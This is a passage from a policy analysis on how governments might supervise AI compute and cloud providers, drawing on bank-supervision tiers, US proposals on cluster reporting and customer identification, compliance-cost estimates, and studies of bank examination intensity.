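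The overseer has much weaker powers to force changes than a bank supervisor. It can issue recommendations on matters such as security and subcontracting, and the provider has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why not. A provider that refuses to supply information or admit inspectors can face daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months, but there is no such penalty for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms suspend or stop using the provider, though this is hard to do when the provider is on the list because its customers can't easily replace it.

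American law has no equivalent system of designation for cloud companies. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, proposes that Congress make cloud computing a critical infrastructure sector and adopt measures to increase competition. Ramzanali says that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold two-thirds of the cloud market and that outages have grounded flights and halted government services. Some customers use several clouds to protect themselves, but moving large datasets takes a long time and providers charge for taking data out. The difficulty of switching is a strong argument for measuring how replaceable a provider is. But the proposal would designate the whole sector, so a supervisor would still need a way to rank the companies in it.

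### The 2024 American proposal on large clusters

The United States came close to collecting an important measure of what computing companies can do. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly handles export controls, proposed a reporting rule for AI developers and owners of large computing clusters. The bureau was carrying out an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023.

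The proposal applied to any American company that had, or planned to acquire within six months, a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training. It also covered companies planning training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Machines belonged to the same cluster if network links faster than 300 gigabits a second connected them, directly or through other machines. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter and then answered its questions within 30 days. The bureau thought no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

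An H100 has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so the cluster threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit or 50,000 at 8-bit. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the other threshold, would take 100,000 H100s about a month, so the rule would have covered the machines that could complete such a run in a reasonable time.

This per-site threshold sorts companies differently from one based on total capacity. CoreWeave had perhaps 750,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 15 times the lower figure, but they were spread over 43 data centers. The average of roughly 17,000 per site is well below the threshold, although the largest sites may have exceeded it. Colossus 1, which SpaceX rents to Anthropic, has six times the lower figure in a single data center. The proposal also applied to owners without outside customers, so it would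 have reached Meta as well as the cloud companies.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, and the proposal stalled. The proposal would only have required reports, with no examinations or tiers. But a supervisor would need those reports before it could rank providers by their clusters, and the government did not collect any under the rule.

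### Candidate indicators for computing companies

Nobody has built a G-SIB-style score for companies that operate AI chips. Banking and the two examples above suggest four indicators that a supervisor could start with.

| Indicator | What it would capture | Where the figure would come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest connected cluster | Whether a leading model could be trained there | Network plans, chip inventories and site visits | Developers may learn to train across many weakly connected sites |
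| Share of capacity rented to frontier developers | How much the most capable AI systems depend on the provider | Contracts and billing records | Resellers can hide the final customer |
| Tenants with no substitute | The damage an outage would do | Reports from the tenants | Tenants may not know until they try to move |
| Security of stored models | The chance that someone steals a valuable model | Customers' declarations and security tests | Judging security takes an examination |

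It would be better to rank providers by how much capacity they rent to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, than by the share of their capacity they rent to them. The share alone would mislead because a firm that rented its only 500 chips to Anthropic would score 100 percent, while a provider that rented 300,000 of its 500,000 H100-equivalents to frontier developers would score 60 percent. Ranked by the amount rented, the firm would count for 500 and the provider for 300,000.

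Tenants with no substitute provider could include AI developers as well as hospitals and government agencies. Colossus 1 has about a quarter as much capacity as Anthropic was using in total in December 2025. If that site went down, Anthropic might struggle to find 300,000 spare H100-equivalents at short notice. A supervisor could ask each large tenant how long it would take to move, then count those that would need more than, say, a week.

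Security depends on both what a provider stores and how well it protects it. A supervisor can learn whether a provider stores valuable models by asking its customers, before visiting the site. Judging how well the provider protects those models requires an examination, so basing tiers on protection would mean examining every firm closely just to decide which firms need close examination. It would be more practical to set the tier by what the provider stores and use the quality of its protection to decide how many hours it gets within that tier. This would also avoid rewarding good security with less scrutiny, which would leave nobody checking whether the security remained good.

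Adding the indicators together, as the G-SIB score does, could hide the firms that matter most. Suppose a provider has 3 percent of the world's valuable stored models, 0.1 percent on each of two other indicators and nothing on the fourth. Its average is 0.8 percent. A provider with 1 percent on all four would rank above it, although the first would be a much more attractive target for theft. Adding makes more sense in banking, where all the categories help to estimate the damage from a single event, the bank's failure. The indicators for computing relate to different events, such as a stolen model, a secret training run or a hospital outage. The European test for significant banks, where meeting any one criterion is enough, is therefore a better model for computing.

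### Opacity, cost and lobbying

The usual objections to scores are that companies can't understand them, that they are expensive to calculate, and that every detail gives someone a reason to lobby. A cutoff of 100,000 chips is easy to understand, though counting the chips may take some work, while a formula with 12 indicators is harder for both legislators and companies to follow.

Opacity is the easiest problem to fix. The G-SIB formula, its weights and the world totals are public, so a bank can calculate its own score. EU authorities rely more on judgment when they designate providers, but they send a provider their assessment and give it six weeks to reply before they decide.

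Ranking firms on several indicators adds compliance costs. The Federal Reserve calls even the American tailoring rule, which uses only a few, "quite complicated". Silicon Valley Bank and its supervisors both spent considerable effort working out which rules applied and when, and the bank regularly hired consultants to help. A small GPU reseller could not afford that. Bank regulators limit the cost by requiring the detailed report behind the G-SIB score only from large firms, generally those with at least $100 billion in assets. A computing supervisor could ask small providers two or three simple questions and require full figures only from those with large fleets or worrying answers.

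Lobbying is the most serious of the three problems. The cap on substitutability shows how much can depend on a technical detail. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that designed the score, added the cap because substitutability was having a bigger effect than intended on banks that dominate payments, custody and underwriting. The change was defensible, but it reduced the weight of irreplaceability for the banks that are hardest to replace, and few people outside banking would have noticed. Hyperscalers could pay experts to argue for years about the definition of a connected cluster, while a neocloud might not be able to send anyone.

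Simple cutoffs attract lobbying as well. Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion in 2018, and L-Bank got an exemption by name after it lost in court. Those changes were at least easy for outsiders to see. Banks can also adjust the figures behind a score around the reporting date, which is one reason the Federal Reserve proposed in March 2026 to replace some year-end figures with averages over the year. A supervisor of cloud providers could make both lobbying and manipulation harder by using few indicators, publishing how each proposed change would affect every large provider's score, and keeping the power to move a firm up when the formula plainly leaves something out.

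## The case for minimum duties on every provider, however small

A supervisor that ranks providers by size or importance could leave hundreds of small ones unsupervised, perhaps without knowing that they exist. This would make supervision ineffective against some kinds of misuse, because a customer refused by a large provider can go to a small one. On this view, a few basic duties, such as registering, checking customers' identities and keeping records, should apply to every company that rents out computing.

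Suppose 100 criminals rent computing, 95 from large providers that must check their customers and five from small providers that don't have to. If the checks lead the large providers to refuse all 95, and none of them moves to a small provider, misuse falls by 95 percent. If 60 percent of them do move, 62 criminals are still operating, including the original five, and misuse falls by only 38 percent. In general, the reduction equals the share of misuse that the checks catch, multiplied by the share of refused customers who give up. No good estimate of that second share exists for computing.

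The argument applies only to work that a small provider's machines can handle, such as a hacking campaign or the use of a stolen model. A reseller with 50 customers may be the easiest place for a criminal to open an account, even though an outage there would affect few people. A supervisor should therefore look hardest at small firms for misuse and at large firms for disruption.

### The 2024 proposal on customer identification

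In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed duties of this kind in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which would have required cloud infrastructure companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. BIS considered excluding small companies but decided against it, arguing that attackers could use even a small provider to reach the wider network. It also warned that attackers who have finished with one provider "can quickly move to replacement infrastructure" at another.

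The proposal covered every American person or company offering "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. It excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. It included free trials, proxy services and networks that deliver web content, so many of the companies affected would have had nothing to do with AI. Someone renting out one spare graphics card through a marketplace such as Vast.ai would presumably have counted as a provider too.

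Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification program. Before opening an account, it would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would then work out whether the customer, or anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it, was foreign. If so, it would verify their identities and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Every year the provider would certify to the Commerce Department that the program was up to date and disclose how often it had failed to verify someone. A new provider would have to file its first certification before accepting any foreign customer.

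American resellers counted as providers, but a company that only resold capacity could adopt its supplier's program instead of writing its own. Foreign resellers are harder for an American agency to reach, so BIS put the duty on their American suppliers. A supplier could deal only with foreign resellers that ran an adequate program, and had to give BIS a copy of the program within ten days of a request. If a reseller failed to fix a known problem, the supplier had 30 days to end the relationship.

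Providers also had to tell BIS when a deal with a foreign customer could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. BIS would define such models later, possibly by the amount of computing used to train them. The report was due within 15 days and would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. A foreign reseller would report through its American supplier. The duty covered only models that met BIS's definition, but it applied to providers of any size.

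The proposal let providers verify customers' identities with documents or by other means, as long as the program suited the provider's size, products and customers. A provider could also apply for an exemption from the identification rules if it had a good program for detecting and stopping abuse. BIS would consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and worked with other companies to detect attacks. An exempt provider would still have had to report AI training.

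Large providers would probably have found it easier than small ones to get an exemption. Applicants needed a written program approved by senior management, and the commerce secretary had to consult the heads of four other departments or agencies before granting an exemption. A reseller with six employees would more likely have copied its supplier's program.

BIS would have read providers' certifications and chosen which providers to assess based on risk, rather than examining all of them on a schedule. It might have picked a provider because foreign hackers seemed likely to use its services or because it had failed to file. It could then have reassessed the provider every year, asked for an audit or recommended repairs. The proposal therefore applied the same basic rules to every provider but let the intensity of supervision vary.

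### What became of the proposal, and newer measures on remote access

The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three priority actions for BIS, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. Customer identification is not on the list, which suggests that finishing the proposal is not a priority, though it doesn't prove that the department has withdrawn it.

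Part of its legal basis is also gone. The checks on direct customers came from an executive order of January 2021. The AI training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers came from the Biden order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so BIS would need another basis for them.

Washington has since concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips they can't legally buy. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). At the time, BIS did not regard cloud computing services as exports. The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled chips and punish violations. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in June the advocacy group FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still urged Congress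 to pass it.

A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). This would do little about displacement, since a provider that doesn't check its customers has nothing to report.

BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. Its rule on remote access, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies when a data center that already has the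 chips starts providing that much computing to such customers. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get a license. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

"Significant" means more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing, measured by what these customers receive rather than by the provider's size. A neocloud with 1,000 H100s could exceed that threshold with one tenant, while a hyperscaler with few Chinese customers could stay below it. To comply, a provider of any size has to know where its larger customers and their parent companies are headquartered. But the rule doesn't create a register of providers or a program of examinations. It also applies based on who the customer is rather than what the customer does, so it doesn't cover an American criminal who rents 50 chips.

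### How the United States supervises small money transmitters

American law on money laundering has faced the same displacement problem for decades. Money transmitters, which take money from one person and deliver it to another, range from multinational companies to single shops that send migrants' wages home. If only large transmitters had to identify their customers, criminals would use the small ones.

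Under the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, a money transmitter of any size must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network within 180 days of starting business and renew every two years. It also needs a written program against money laundering that fits its size, location and business. It must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more, including who sent them, and report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more. Most states also require a license.

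Money transmitters have no permanent team of examiners assigned to them. The Internal Revenue Service examines them for the federal government, choosing many of them based on risk, and state regulators conduct their own examinations. A shop that only acts as an agent for a larger transmitter doesn't have to register separately, but the larger company must keep a list of its agents. A computing marketplace could similarly register on behalf of the hobbyists who offer machines through it, so the supervisor wouldn't have to handle thousands of separate registrations from tiny providers.

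The money-laundering rules cover every transmitter but set cutoffs by transaction size. BIS's 2024 proposal had no such cutoff for identity checks, so a foreign student on a free trial would have needed the same verification as a company renting 10,000 chips. A rule for AI computing could cover every provider and still exempt small rentals from the full check, perhaps requiring only a valid payment card.

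Under this model, registration can become a formality. In 2018 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration published an audit called *The Internal Revenue Service's Bank Secrecy Act Program Has Minimal Impact on Compliance*. A computing supervisor could have just as little impact if it collected thousands of certifications but rarely visited providers.

Large companies that are made responsible for small ones may also stop doing business with them. Banks have closed the accounts of many money transmitters because checking the transmitters cost more than their accounts earned. A hyperscaler that had to answer for a foreign reseller's customers might drop the reseller for the same reason, and honest customers would lose a supplier.

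### Investigations involving small and new companies

Export-control cases give this argument some support. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a little-known Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Prosecutors said the company and its owner had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A supervisor that watched only famous companies would have had no reason to look at this one. However, Hao Global dealt in chips and did not rent out computing, so a register of cloud providers would not have included it either.

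Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that also operates data centers in Malaysia, is closer to the providers a computing supervisor would oversee. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese firms get around US export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in *Washington Closes Remote-Access Loophole On AI Chips As Congressional Scrutiny Of Nvidia* (Prior, 2026), the company said that it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and has hired outside lawyers to carry out an internal investigation. Prior cites no official charge against it.

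Megaspeed is also a better example of a new provider than of a small one, since it dates only from 2023 and, according to the Times, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. A company of that size would eventually have exceeded a size cutoff. If it had been required to register before accepting customers, a supervisor with authority over a company in Singapore would have learned about it much sooner.

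Two cases can't show that small providers are riskier than large ones. Investigators publish the cases they find, and nobody knows how many they miss at providers of any size.

### What compliance would cost a small provider

The main objection is cost, which weighs most heavily on small firms. *Scale Matters* (2016), by Dahl, Meyer and Neely of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports evidence of this from a survey of banks by state supervisors. Compliance took 8.7 percent of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, compared with 2.9 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. These figures are the banks' own estimates and cover all banking regulation, which is much broader than identity checks, but a threefold difference is still too large to ignore.

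BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is based on 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, 99 percent of which have 500 or fewer employees, although BIS thought most of them don't resell cloud services.

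The costs for a single company are more informative. They follow from BIS's assumptions about working hours and wages, with one-time costs spread over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate:

| Task | Low estimate, per year | High estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rule and writing a program | $1,496 | $1,496 |
| Checking new foreign accounts | $3,894 (100 accounts) | $38,940 (1,000 accounts) |
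| Updating the program | $4,872 (one update) | $39,624 (three updates) |
| Yearly certification | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Guiding foreign resellers, and handling reports on them and on AI training | $6,177 | $13,093 |
| Total | $18,168 | $96,770 |

A provider without foreign resellers or large foreign AI customers could skip the last task, so it would pay about $12,000 to $84,000. For a reseller with $1 million in revenue, that is 1.2 to 8.4 percent of revenue, and the upper end could easily wipe out its profit. For a neocloud with $5 billion in revenue, even ten times the high estimate would be about 0.02 percent.

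Most of the high estimate comes from checking 1,000 new foreign accounts and updating the program three times a year. A reseller with $1 million in revenue is unlikely to do either, so its cost would probably be closer to the low estimate. But BIS assumed that checking each account would take only 20 minutes, which seems too short for a foreign company with several layers of owners.

Industry groups objected. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the Department of Commerce it had "grave concerns" about harm to a wide range of companies and to the privacy of internet users. Commenters in a 2021 round had warned that compliance would be expensive and that skilled attackers would get past identity checks anyway. The think tank ITIF agreed with the policy's goal but argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that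 the proposed solutions would be ineffective.

Displacement can also undermine the rule itself, because some customers will go abroad if every American provider checks them. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen called customer identification an important step despite its limits, but they advised BIS to delay monitoring AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. The case for including the smallest American reseller is weaker if a customer can get the same machines from a foreign provider with fewer questions.

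Supporters of minimum duties can reply that registration, record-keeping and occasional checks cost far less than regular examinations. On BIS's figures, the yearly certification alone would cost a company less than $4,000. BIS expected two officials to spend an average of 20 hours in total on each company's filing, while Federal Reserve supervisors spent roughly 300 hours a year on each of the smaller banks in Eisenbach and colleagues' sample. BIS put the cost of reviewing 500 filings at $409,200, but its own hours and wages come to about $1 million.

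If there really were 1,837 providers, examining each for 300 hours a year would take about 550,000 hours. Reading a filing from each would take about 37,000 hours, and examining a random 5 percent for 300 hours each would add about 28,000. The total, roughly 65,000 hours, is 12 percent of the time needed to examine everyone. The real saving could be smaller, because a full examination of a small reseller should take much less time than one of a bank with over $1 billion in assets.

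Random checks at that rate would catch few offenders by themselves. A dishonest provider would have an 86 percent chance of going three years without a visit. The supervisor would need to direct extra visits at suspicious firms, as BIS planned to do, and impose penalties large enough to deter a company that expects to escape inspection. It would also need to look for providers that never registered, for example by comparing the register with chip sellers' customer lists and hyperscalers' lists of resellers.

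## The case against permanent supervision, and what studies of closer examination found

Sceptics doubt that closer supervision does much good, and their best argument about AI cloud providers is that the reason for examining banks doesn't apply to them. Governments insure bank deposits, so depositors have little reason to ask how a bank uses their money, and a reckless bank can keep attracting deposits. If the bank fails, the insurance fund pays. Examiners do some of the checking that depositors would do if their own money were at risk. Nobody insures the money that investors lend to CoreWeave, and the high yields on some of its bonds suggest that those investors are taking the risk into account.

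The lack of insured deposits is a good argument against copying all of bank supervision at neoclouds, though it doesn't rule out a permanent team with a different job. Such a team would have little reason to check every morning whether the company can pay its bondholders. But the harm doesn't fall on lenders when someone steals an AI model from a data center and uses it to attack a hospital, so they won't press the company to prevent it. Governments already keep permanent inspectors in some industries that hold no deposits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at nuclear power plants because an accident would mostly hurt people who don't own the plant.

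### How a permanent team can go wrong

A team that stays all year can end up focusing on paperwork, because checking that a company has a written policy is easier than finding out whether the policy works. The people now running the Federal Reserve's supervision think this happened at banks. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) tell examiners not to devote "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" that pose no material risk to a bank's soundness. To order a repair on grounds of soundness, examiners must now show that the problem has significantly harmed the bank's finances or has a significant probability of doing so. They can still mention smaller shortcomings, but the bank doesn't have to act on them.

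The memo also changes how examiners close a case. If a bank's internal auditors confirm that it has fixed a problem, examiners normally have to rely on that confirmation, and they can't keep the case open to see whether the fix lasts. Before examiners review one subject at several large banks at once, a senior official must now decide that the benefits outweigh the costs.

Guynn and Williams want supervisors to devote relatively more resources to large, complex and systemically important banks and less to the others, but they don't propose to withdraw the permanent teams. When the Federal Reserve (2025) released information about an earlier version of the principles, Bowman said the aim was to sharpen the focus of supervision, not to narrow it. The memo is therefore evidence that permanent teams can spend their time badly, but Guynn and Williams evidently think the teams are worth keeping.

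In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) argued against scaling back supervision. He said bad management tends to appear as inconsistent procedures and unclear responsibilities before it causes a shortage of capital or cash, so an examiner who waits for financial harm will usually be late. Barr also objected to relying on a bank's own auditors. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had tried something similar, and its inspector general criticised the practice in 2018. Barr expected a planned 30 percent cut in supervision staff at the Federal Reserve's Washington headquarters by the end of 2026 to slow supervisors further.

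Barr's side of this argument is stronger for computing. A bank examiner who stops reading procedures can look at capital and loan losses instead. No such figure exists for the risk that a cloud company will let a thief reach a customer's model, so an examiner would have to study procedures, such as who can log in to the machines and how staff check new customers. Examiners would find it hard to avoid drifting toward paperwork unless they also tested the procedures, for instance by trying to open an account under a false name.

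Permanent teams can also grow too close to the firm. People who work beside the same managers for years may come to share their view of what is normal, or hope for a job with them. The OCC rotates its examiners-in-charge for this reason. The danger could be greater in computing, where few people understand the largest AI clusters and the companies that run them pay far more than a government can.

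A large supervisory team can also miss trouble. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on derivatives trades run from its London office, while dozens of OCC examiners worked at the bank. Sceptics say permanent supervision creates false comfort, because customers and lenders relax their own checks when they assume officials are watching. In computing, hyperscalers might even use a permanent government team as a selling point, drawing security-conscious customers away from neoclouds that are just as careful.

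A less familiar worry is that supervisors may be too close to politicians. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), a White House office recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center, which is supposed to be independent, to report to it informally. A permanent team at Amazon or Microsoft would learn much about the company's customers, including some the White House dislikes. Annual visits would be better in this respect because examiners would learn less.

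### The dispute over evaluators in AI laboratories

The AI industry's closest equivalent to a resident examiner is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI laboratory. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies take in evaluators with "employee-like access". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, included them in an outline for legislation, alongside risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and limits on the speed of development. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and a White House accord that the leading laboratories signed in September recommended similar steps.

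David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks argued the plan would impose fixed costs. A big laboratory with one family of models can absorb them, he said, but they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

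Economists usually use "capture" to mean that an agency has come to serve the industry it regulates, which could happen if resident examiners grow too friendly with the firms they supervise. Sacks uses it to mean that established companies are asking for rules that would keep out their rivals. Rotating examiners every year would do nothing about the problem Sacks describes.

Beyond costs, Sacks also objects to the fears that AI could harm people, which he described in September as "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Others distrust Amodei for the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow. Karpf calls the present race between unregulated companies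 "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

The whole dispute concerns companies that develop AI models, not those that run data centers. If the fixed-cost argument is applied to data center companies, it is strongest against duties that fall on all of them and much weaker against a permanent team at Google. A growing neocloud is the difficult case, because entering the top tier would impose a cost that its smaller competitors avoid and its much larger ones could easily absorb, so the hyperscalers would benefit most.

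### Similar banks with different amounts of attention

Researchers have tested whether closer supervision makes banks safer. Like Eisenbach and colleagues, they looked for banks that got more or less attention from supervisors for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) compares similar banks across the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose borders have hardly changed since 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A $20 billion bank is therefore one of the most important banks in some districts and a minor one in others. The paper counts a bank as "top" if it was among the five largest in its district or close in size to the fifth. It matches each top bank with two banks in other districts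 that were similar in size, complexity and business but ranked lower in their own districts.

Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 confirm that the top banks received about twice as many hours as their matches. The economists compared the banks' performance from 1991 to 2014, using 2,959 quarterly observations of top banks. On average, bad loans were 0.48 percentage points lower at the top banks, about a quarter less than at their matches, and profits fluctuated 60 percent as much. The economists associate 20 percent more supervisory hours with a 9 to 10 percent fall in the volatility of earnings, a reduction that protects a bank about as well as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital.

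The closely watched banks were just as profitable as the others, and they didn't grow significantly more slowly. One version of the analysis puts their growth 0.5 to 0.6 points a year lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came in downturns, when bad loans rose less at the closely watched banks, so a supervisor judged only on the good years might seem to have achieved very little.

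Hirtle and colleagues can't say which supervisory activities made the difference. The top banks had no more formal orders to fix problems than the banks they were matched with, and were no more likely to have a risk committee or a chief risk officer. Frequent conversations with supervisors may have been enough, or the managers of locally important banks may be cautious for some other reason. The economists controlled for market share and, in one version, for recent profits and growth, but a bank's rank isn't random, and they accept that unmeasured differences might explain part of the result.

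Sceptics of permanent teams can also point out that the best-known evidence for closer supervision comes from banks that would mostly be too small for a dedicated team under today's tiers. JPMorgan and the other giants drop out of the matched sample because they have no match in another district. The largest top bank left in the sample had just under $100 billion in assets, the level at which the Federal Reserve now begins continuous supervision.

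### Similar banks with different examination intervals

Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied much smaller banks. They compared banks just under the size limit for the 18-month examination cycle with banks just over it. The two groups should differ little except in how often examiners visit. The limit rose from $250 million to $500 million in 2006, so they could also check whether a difference at $250 million came from the rule or from something else about banks of that size.

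Using data from 1994 to 2012, they estimated what happens when the gap between examinations shrinks by 100 days, which is roughly how much it changes at the cutoff:

| Measure | Estimated change | Average over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | Up 1.68 percentage points | About 12% |
| Bad loans, as a share of all loans | Down 0.64 points | About 1% |
| Loans written off, as a share of all loans | Down 0.09 points | About 0.4% |
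| Money set aside for losses, as a share of all loans | Down 0.16 points | About 0.4% |

Interest income relative to total loans did not change significantly. The banks seem to have earned more because they lost less on bad loans.

The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. An examination about three months earlier reportedly cuts bad loans by nearly two-thirds of the average, while Hirtle and colleagues found a reduction of about a quarter at banks that got twice the hours. Sun (2014), discussing the paper at a conference, pointed out the odd implication that if examiners can lower a bank's risk and raise its profits at the same time, the bank was not making the best of its opportunities before they came. That may be true of a small-town lender with few specialists, but it is less likely at a company with thousands of them.

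Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, pointed out that this research covers community banks and can't be generalised to large American ones. The estimates apply to banks near the cutoff, so they help a supervisor choose between two examination intervals but are of little help in deciding whether to put a permanent team at a very large firm.

Evidence suggests that the private information examiners collect at a bank loses its value after six to twelve quarters, and sooner if the bank is in trouble. An 18-month interval between examinations is at the short end of that range. At a company that doubles in nine months, much of what examiners learned would presumably go out of date faster.

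### What happened when supervision weakened

In 1983 the regional body that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff stayed behind, which left the region short of examiners for reasons unrelated to the lenders. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used this sudden loss of oversight as a natural experiment. The lenders made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, and more of them failed. Their failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close lenders that were already insolvent.

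This is the most alarming result in the literature, but it also fits the sceptics' argument about deposits. Many savings and loans had little of their own money left to lose in the 1980s, and insured depositors kept funding them however they invested. A neocloud that lost its examiners would still have to persuade lenders to fund it, knowing they could lose everything they lent. The experiment also took place in one region, and Texas had an oil boom and bust that decade, which makes it harder to separate the effect of missing examiners from that of a collapsing property market.

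Later research on the closure of supervisors' local offices, which Hirtle and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion. Banks whose supervisors moved farther away took more risk and earned less. If being close to banks mainly made supervisors lenient, the opposite should have happened.

### Inspections in Italy and the move to the ECB

Several European studies follow individual loans, so they can show which borrowers lose credit when supervision tightens. Passalacqua and co-authors studied Italian banks, where the Bank of Italy's choice of which eligible banks to inspect was close to random, and compared inspected banks with similar ones that were not inspected. After an inspection, banks admitted that more of their existing loans had gone bad. They lent less for a while, but the cuts fell on weak companies, and new lending shifted toward more productive ones. The study measures the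 effect of a single inspection, so it provides little evidence about what a permanent team would add.

Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) found a similar pattern in Brazil, where the central bank uses software to help supervise banks. Banks that the system brought under scrutiny revealed inconsistencies in their risk reports and tightened credit to less creditworthy firms. The economists think the banks were responding to informal pressure. Supervision may therefore provide some of its benefit without a permanent on-site team.

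Altavilla and co-authors used loan records from 15 European countries to study what changed when the ECB began supervising banks in 2014. Banks that moved to ECB supervision lent less to very risky firms and more to firms that were paying on time. The economists attribute this more to the ECB's larger and better-qualified staff than to its distance from national politics. This indirectly supports spending more on supervision, but the banks got a new supervisor and closer attention at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

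Fiordelisi and co-authors studied the same change over a shorter period but found that banks due to move to the ECB cut their lending relative to smaller banks that were staying with national authorities. They apparently did so to raise their capital ratios before the ECB examined their books. The study can't separate the effect of expecting permanent supervision from the effect of a single, unusually severe inspection, or show whether lending would have stayed lower after the inspection.

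### Where the studies clash

Nearly all these researchers found that closer supervision reduced risk, but their findings on lending differ. Lending fell before the ECB took over supervision, fell temporarily after Italian inspections, and was not clearly different at the closely supervised American banks. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Hirtle and colleagues compared banks that had mostly received the same level of attention for years, while the European economists studied banks just as supervision tightened. Companies may cut back when a stricter supervisor arrives and recover once they know what it expects.

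The savings and loan case fits less well, since lenders grew faster with fewer examiners, which implies that supervision had been slowing their growth. But slower growth isn't a loss if the extra loans would have gone bad. Similarly, a neocloud that delayed a new site for a month to finish its security checks would lose some revenue, and whether the delay was worthwhile would depend on what the checks found.

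Older research comparing countries is much more pessimistic. Rezende and Wu quote the economist Ross Levine's conclusion that outside the countries with the best political institutions, giving supervisors more power "hurts bank development" and makes lending more corrupt. This research concerns supervisors' legal powers rather than hours or examinations. It is also weaker evidence about cause and effect, because countries often strengthen supervision in response to trouble at their banks. It is still a fair warning to a government whose supervisors can't resist political pressure.

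None of these economists has measured the effect of permanent teams at very large banks separately. The ECB studies come closest because they include some of Europe's largest banks, but they also include banks with little more than €30 billion in assets. None of the economists compared a team based at the bank with visiting examiners who spend the same number of hours there. The case for permanent teams at the largest banks therefore rests mostly on the damage that the failure of such a bank would do and on the assumption that what helps at medium-sized banks also helps at the largest.

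Researchers may soon have more evidence about smaller banks, because the recent increase in the size limit for 18-month examinations lets them repeat Rezende and Wu's test on banks about ten times as large. The effects of the Federal Reserve's staff cuts will be harder to study, because the cuts affect many banks at once and leave few others for comparison.

### What carries over to computing companies

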